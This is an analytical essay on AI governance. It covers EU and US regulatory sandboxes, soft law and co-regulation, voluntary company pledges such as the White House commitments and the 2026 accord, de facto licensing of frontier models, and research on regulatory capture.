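The AI Act originally required each EU member state to set up an AI sandbox by August 2026, but this year's amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament. They also allow the EU's AI Office to set up its own sandbox.

Only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed on the one-year extension in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Ahern, cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), found that in August 2025 Spain's sandbox was running, five countries were setting theirs up and four had said they would. Other counts are higher. artificialintelligenceact.eu treats Denmark's as operational, and *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that many member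 states had already set one up. The counts probably differ because some include AI sandboxes that don't yet meet the Act's requirements.

The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that AI firms may choose the least strict national sandbox. In early December 2026, the EU member states agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. But the principles aren't binding, so a country can still use a lax sandbox to attract firms.

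In Europe, a sandbox helps a firm prepare to comply with a strict AI law. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so sandboxes there mostly offer relief from state laws or from federal rules written without AI in mind. Utah created a scheme in 2024, and a 2025 Texas law allows trials of up to 36 months. IAPP's 2025 survey lists Delaware's sandbox as approved and Oklahoma's as proposed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also supports sandboxes.

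The main federal proposal is the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. This criticism has some force, because a waiver that could last ten years is closer to a repeal than to a test.

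### Whether a bounded trial can test a general-purpose model

Sandboxes suit AI products with a narrow use, because a regulator can say in advance who will use them and what a serious failure would look like. In November 2026 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced a sandbox for digital mental health technologies (*AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). A serious failure there would be, for example, an app that misses signs that a user is suicidal.

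Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, which people may use for anything from homework to fraud. Ahern argues in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* that small experiments give rapid feedback and limit the consequences of failure. But a small trial is likely to miss rare harms. If a model causes no serious harm in 10,000 trial uses, a standard statistical rule lets the regulator be 95% confident only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3 in 10,000. If people later use the model 100 million times a day, a rate at that upper limit would mean about 30,000 cases of serious harm daily.

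Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that people will use the model after release as they did in the trial. Someone who knows a regulator is watching is unlikely to ask for help with a scam. Some harms also appear only at scale, such as when millions of people write job applications with AI, which can swamp employers. And developers update their models, so the results may not apply to next year's version.

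The OECD notes that AI may need longer trials and more users than sandboxes usually allow. But a trial of a general-purpose model with millions of users and no fixed end date would be hard to distinguish from a release.

A sandbox can still test one application of such a model, such as a hiring tool, or show whether firms can comply with a proposed reporting duty. Regulators would learn more about the model itself from experts who try to make it do dangerous things before release, and from monitoring it afterwards. The experts can search directly for the rare failures, which a small trial would find only by luck.

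## Soft law, co-regulation and the charge of industry self-regulation

General-purpose AI models are too broad to test well in a sandbox, and governments have relied heavily on codes and pledges to govern them. These are forms of soft law, which also includes guidance and standards. Soft law is not legally binding in itself, unlike hard law, which a state can enforce.

Who writes the rules is a separate question from whether they are binding. In self-regulation, an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. In co-regulation, the industry writes or administers the rules, but a public authority backs or supervises them. A ministry's guidance on chatbots is soft law but not self-regulation, because the ministry wrote it. A bar association's rules for lawyers may be self-regulation, yet a lawyer who breaks them can lose the right to practise.

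### Five degrees of state involvement

The World Economic Forum's 2020 toolkit sorts industry-led schemes into five types by what the state contributes. Several of the AI schemes in the right-hand column are newer than the toolkit, and some fit its types only roughly.

| Type | What the state contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit | Little or no explicit support | Partnership on AI |
| Facilitated | Explicit support, but no statute behind the scheme | Singapore's model framework |
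| Devolved | Statutory powers, which it hands to an industry body | An industry council that licenses an occupation |
| Delegated | A statutory duty, which an industry body carries out for a public authority | Technical standards for the EU's AI Act |
| Cooperative | A statute, which the regulator and the firms apply together | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI |

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a non-profit to develop good practice with researchers and civil society groups. Its members can ignore its recommendations. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned, saying it had not seen the partnership change the attitudes of its member companies.

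Singapore's government presented its model framework at Davos in 2019. The framework advises companies on matters such as how to explain an AI system's decisions and when a person should review them. The Forum helped write the accompanying guide, which companies use to assess themselves.

The EU's code has a much stronger legal basis. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Makers of the most powerful models must also manage serious risks. The code, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and civil society, explains how to meet these requirements. By August 2025 its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

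Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that stays out must show this in some other way, which the European Commission then assesses. Meta did not sign the code but is still bound by the Act. Even so, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act relies unusually heavily on self-regulation compared with earlier EU product law, and that it leaves companies considerable discretion in interpreting their duties.

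### The Forum's reasons and conditions

The World Economic Forum gives two main reasons for letting industry lead. Codes and voluntary standards can achieve a policy goal sooner than regulation can, which would ease the pacing problem. Companies also know more about their products than regulators do, so they are usually better placed to manage the risks efficiently. The Forum adds that companies tend to design cheaper rules, because they want to keep the cost of compliance down. That is probably true, but the cheapest rules are often those that require very little of companies.

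The knowledge gap between regulators and companies is a reason to involve companies in rule-making, but *Law Proofing the Future* lists it, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make regulatory capture more likely. Capture occurs when a regulator or a rule-making process comes to serve the firms it should govern. An official who depends on a company to explain its product is unlikely to notice what the company leaves out.

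The Forum attaches conditions to industry-led governance. It thinks this approach works best where a company's interests match the regulator's goals, as they often do with product safety, since few firms gain from selling dangerous goods. Where the two differ, it says governments should change the incentives, for example by naming poor performers, and may need to present "a credible threat of regulation". The Forum also wants outside oversight while companies design the rules, and monitoring afterwards. It says the threat of sanctions can make a scheme more effective.

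A credible threat of legislation is hard to reconcile with Schwab's argument. If legislatures are too slow to regulate new technology, companies have little reason to fear that they will. The Forum could answer that a legislature can pass a general law early and let a regulator use it if the voluntary scheme fails. The EU has roughly this arrangement, in which the Act backs the code. But then soft law works best where some hard law already exists, so it can't fully replace slow legislation.

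The Forum's example of industry-led governance, the EU's 2016 code on online hate speech, shows that monitoring can improve compliance but that the improvement can fade. Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Civil society groups then tested them by reporting posts, and the European Commission published the results. Companies reviewed 40% of the reports within a day in 2016, 90% in 2020 and 64% in 2022. More companies had joined by then, so the figures don't track the same group. The rise may also be partly due to a 2017 German law with heavy fines for platforms that left illegal content up.

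### Whether companies keep their AI pledges

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made a set of eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and help people recognise AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched what each company had published before the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator.

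The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The companies did worst at showing that they keep their commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they did not find enough public evidence, so their results do not establish that the companies broke about half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards against theft. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the commitment on model weights hardly suited them. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

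The scores could also overstate the pledges' effect, because companies got credit for anything they would have done anyway. The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. Perhaps membership helped them meet the commitments, but they are also large or well-funded developers with more staff to test models and write reports. Nobody can easily separate these explanations, because the White House set up no system to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what counts as fulfilling them, apply only to companies they suit, and require companies to publish what they have done.

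A newer pledge partly addresses the last of these. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company will set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. An outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, but the public learns nothing from a report that goes only to a company's own board.

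The accord does worse on the Forum's other conditions. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Earlier the same day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. So when the companies signed, the president had already told them, in effect, not to expect regulation if they failed.

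### When a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory

American policy had looked quite different on 2 June 2026, when an executive order invited AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. The arrangement looks like a facilitated scheme on the Forum's scale, because the state openly supports it but no statute backs it.

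Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Conner makes the same case in Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and adds that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers because the administration has not published it.

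"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, which in practice needed official approval. There is less evidence of a settled licensing system, since the evidence comes from two companies within a few weeks. The government was also already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a defence contract, which may have influenced how it treated the company. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is that a president could use secret standards to favour friends and punish critics, with no clear way for a company to appeal.

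*‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a slower route by which voluntary testing can become compulsory. The leading AI developers all sell to the federal government. An agency choosing between suppliers can give extra credit to a company that has put its model through the government's tests. Later it can make the tests a condition of bidding, and its contractors can demand the same from their own suppliers. Something like this happened with FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud computing, which began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and ended up in a statute.

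The Forum's scale sorts schemes by their basis in statute, so it leaves out the pressure a government can put on companies through contracts, export rules or a phone call. Companies are less free under a scheme backed by such pressure than under a pledge, but the public gets few of the benefits of hard law, such as published rules and courts that can review them.

### Who chooses the stakeholders

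Harris Gleckman, a former United Nations official, attacked the Forum's approach to rule-making two years before the white paper on agile governance appeared. *Multi-Stakeholder Governance* (Gleckman, 2016) criticised the Global Redesign Initiative, a project that Schwab and two other Forum leaders began in 2009. The initiative's 600-page report proposed that groups of companies, governments and civil society organisations take over some of the work governments do together in bodies such as the UN. The Transnational Institute, a left-wing research and advocacy group in Amsterdam, published Gleckman's essay.

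Gleckman accepts that companies lobby governments and offer them expertise, but he objects when a group that used to give advice starts making the decisions. A diplomat at a UN conference represents a government under clear rules, whereas an executive in a multistakeholder group has usually just been invited by the organiser. Organisers tend to invite people who will agree with them and leave out those whom the outcome will hurt. The group can then define the problem so narrowly that a market solution looks best. There are no clear rules on who is accountable if things go wrong. Because no intergovernmental body has to approve the arrangement, it can replace public decisions without a vote.

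One of Gleckman's arguments is weak. He cites a 1971 diagram in which Schwab placed the company at the centre, surrounded by its stakeholders, as a sign that the Forum puts corporations at the centre of government too. But the diagram illustrated how to manage a company, so the company was naturally at its centre.

His critique applies only partly to agile governance. He was writing about international problems, where no parliament has authority over the multistakeholder group. Most methods in the Forum's toolkit leave a national regulator in charge, and a legislature can overrule it. But his point about invitations applies directly. According to Gleckman, the Forum's secretariat chose the members of its Global Agenda Councils. One of those councils, chaired by the head of a software trade association, wrote the 2015 principles from which agile governance grew.

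Gleckman also grants that some of these schemes achieve a lot. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, has transformed a significant part of the timber market. A scheme can do good and still have no right to make rules for other people, so evidence that soft law works would not fully answer his criticism.

### Evidence of capture in AI policy

Capture is hard to measure because a rule that companies like may also be a good rule. To prove capture, a researcher would have to show that companies changed the outcome and that the public was worse off as a result. Most research on capture in AI studies how companies try to gain influence, which is easier to show.

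*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. They worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy and ten named influence over academic research. If these experts are right, a voluntary code can be a product of capture when companies offer it to head off a law, though the interviews can't show how often this happens.

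In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and tried to count instances of them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits, and the other 25 came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

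These numbers are weak evidence of how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure its extent. They chose the 25 articles because the articles were about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people read each article. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and no mechanism in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but such low initial agreement suggests that applying the categories depends heavily on the reader's judgement.

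The list is also very broad. It includes breaking copyright law and playing down risks, which may be wrong without giving a company any control over its regulator. Birhane and colleagues think companies justify capture by arguing, among other things, that regulation stifles innovation and that existing rules are excessive or obsolete. Schwab's argument that governments regulate with outdated methods is close to the second. But rules are sometimes obsolete, and counting how often people say so can't show whether they are right.

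The list is more useful as a guide to what to look for. It includes companies that help develop law without any legal mandate, consortia that set standards without other stakeholders, and governments that repeat the industry's view and disregard others. All three are risks of the close collaboration that agile governance recommends. Birhane and colleagues give the EU's code of practice as an example of official weakness, writing that successive drafts diluted it until protections for human rights were optional. Meta's refusal shows that the final text was still too strict for at least one large company.

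### Replies to the critics

The World Economic Forum anticipated much of this criticism. Its toolkit explicitly warns of capture, and says established companies may write rules that keep competitors out or leave old rules alone because those rules protect them. Citizens may find it harder to scrutinise an industry code than a regulation, and without checks and balances companies could rush changes through. The Forum therefore wants governments to assess the impact of co-regulation as they would for a law. These warnings are sensible, but they mostly just remind regulators of risks. The toolkit calls outside oversight necessary but doesn't specify who should provide it or what happens if companies refuse it.

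The most practical defence of soft law is that the alternative is often no rules at all. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that warnings from the AI industry met "political intransigence" in Washington in September 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for oversight that month and that there were no new laws eleven weeks later. A pledge that companies only half keep is still better than no pledge, provided it doesn't delay a law.

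The defence is weakest on that proviso. Tillipman observes that agreeing to a voluntary regime is also the best argument against a mandatory one. The companies' 2023 commitments were supposed to last only until regulation covered the same issues, and the 2026 accord concedes that it may make sense to write its steps into law "over time", but neither set a date. An expiry date would help, since companies would then have to defend their record to renew the arrangement.

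Another reply is that ordinary regulators can be captured too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulated firms often shape rules in their own interest, and that this can happen without corruption. It proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, who would volunteer for certification in return for some protection from lawsuits. This would be close to the "devolved" type on the Forum's scale. But developers would have reason to prefer a lenient certifier, much as banks before 2008 shopped around for favourable credit ratings, so the government would still need to supervise the certifiers closely.

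Critics also make the charge of capture against binding laws. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block the training or release of a model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture". His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that such requirements are fixed costs that large labs can absorb and small developers can't. Some supporters of AI regulation share part of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

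Sacks is hardly a neutral judge of private influence. According to Tillipman, phone calls from him and other technology leaders reportedly stopped Trump from signing the June executive order as planned. The version that Trump signed twelve days later gave the government 30 days with a model instead of 90. Sacks's argument about fixed costs is still sound, and it applies to any law that requires audits. A law could spare start-ups by covering only the most powerful models, but it would then leave out smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which safety advocates also consider dangerous.
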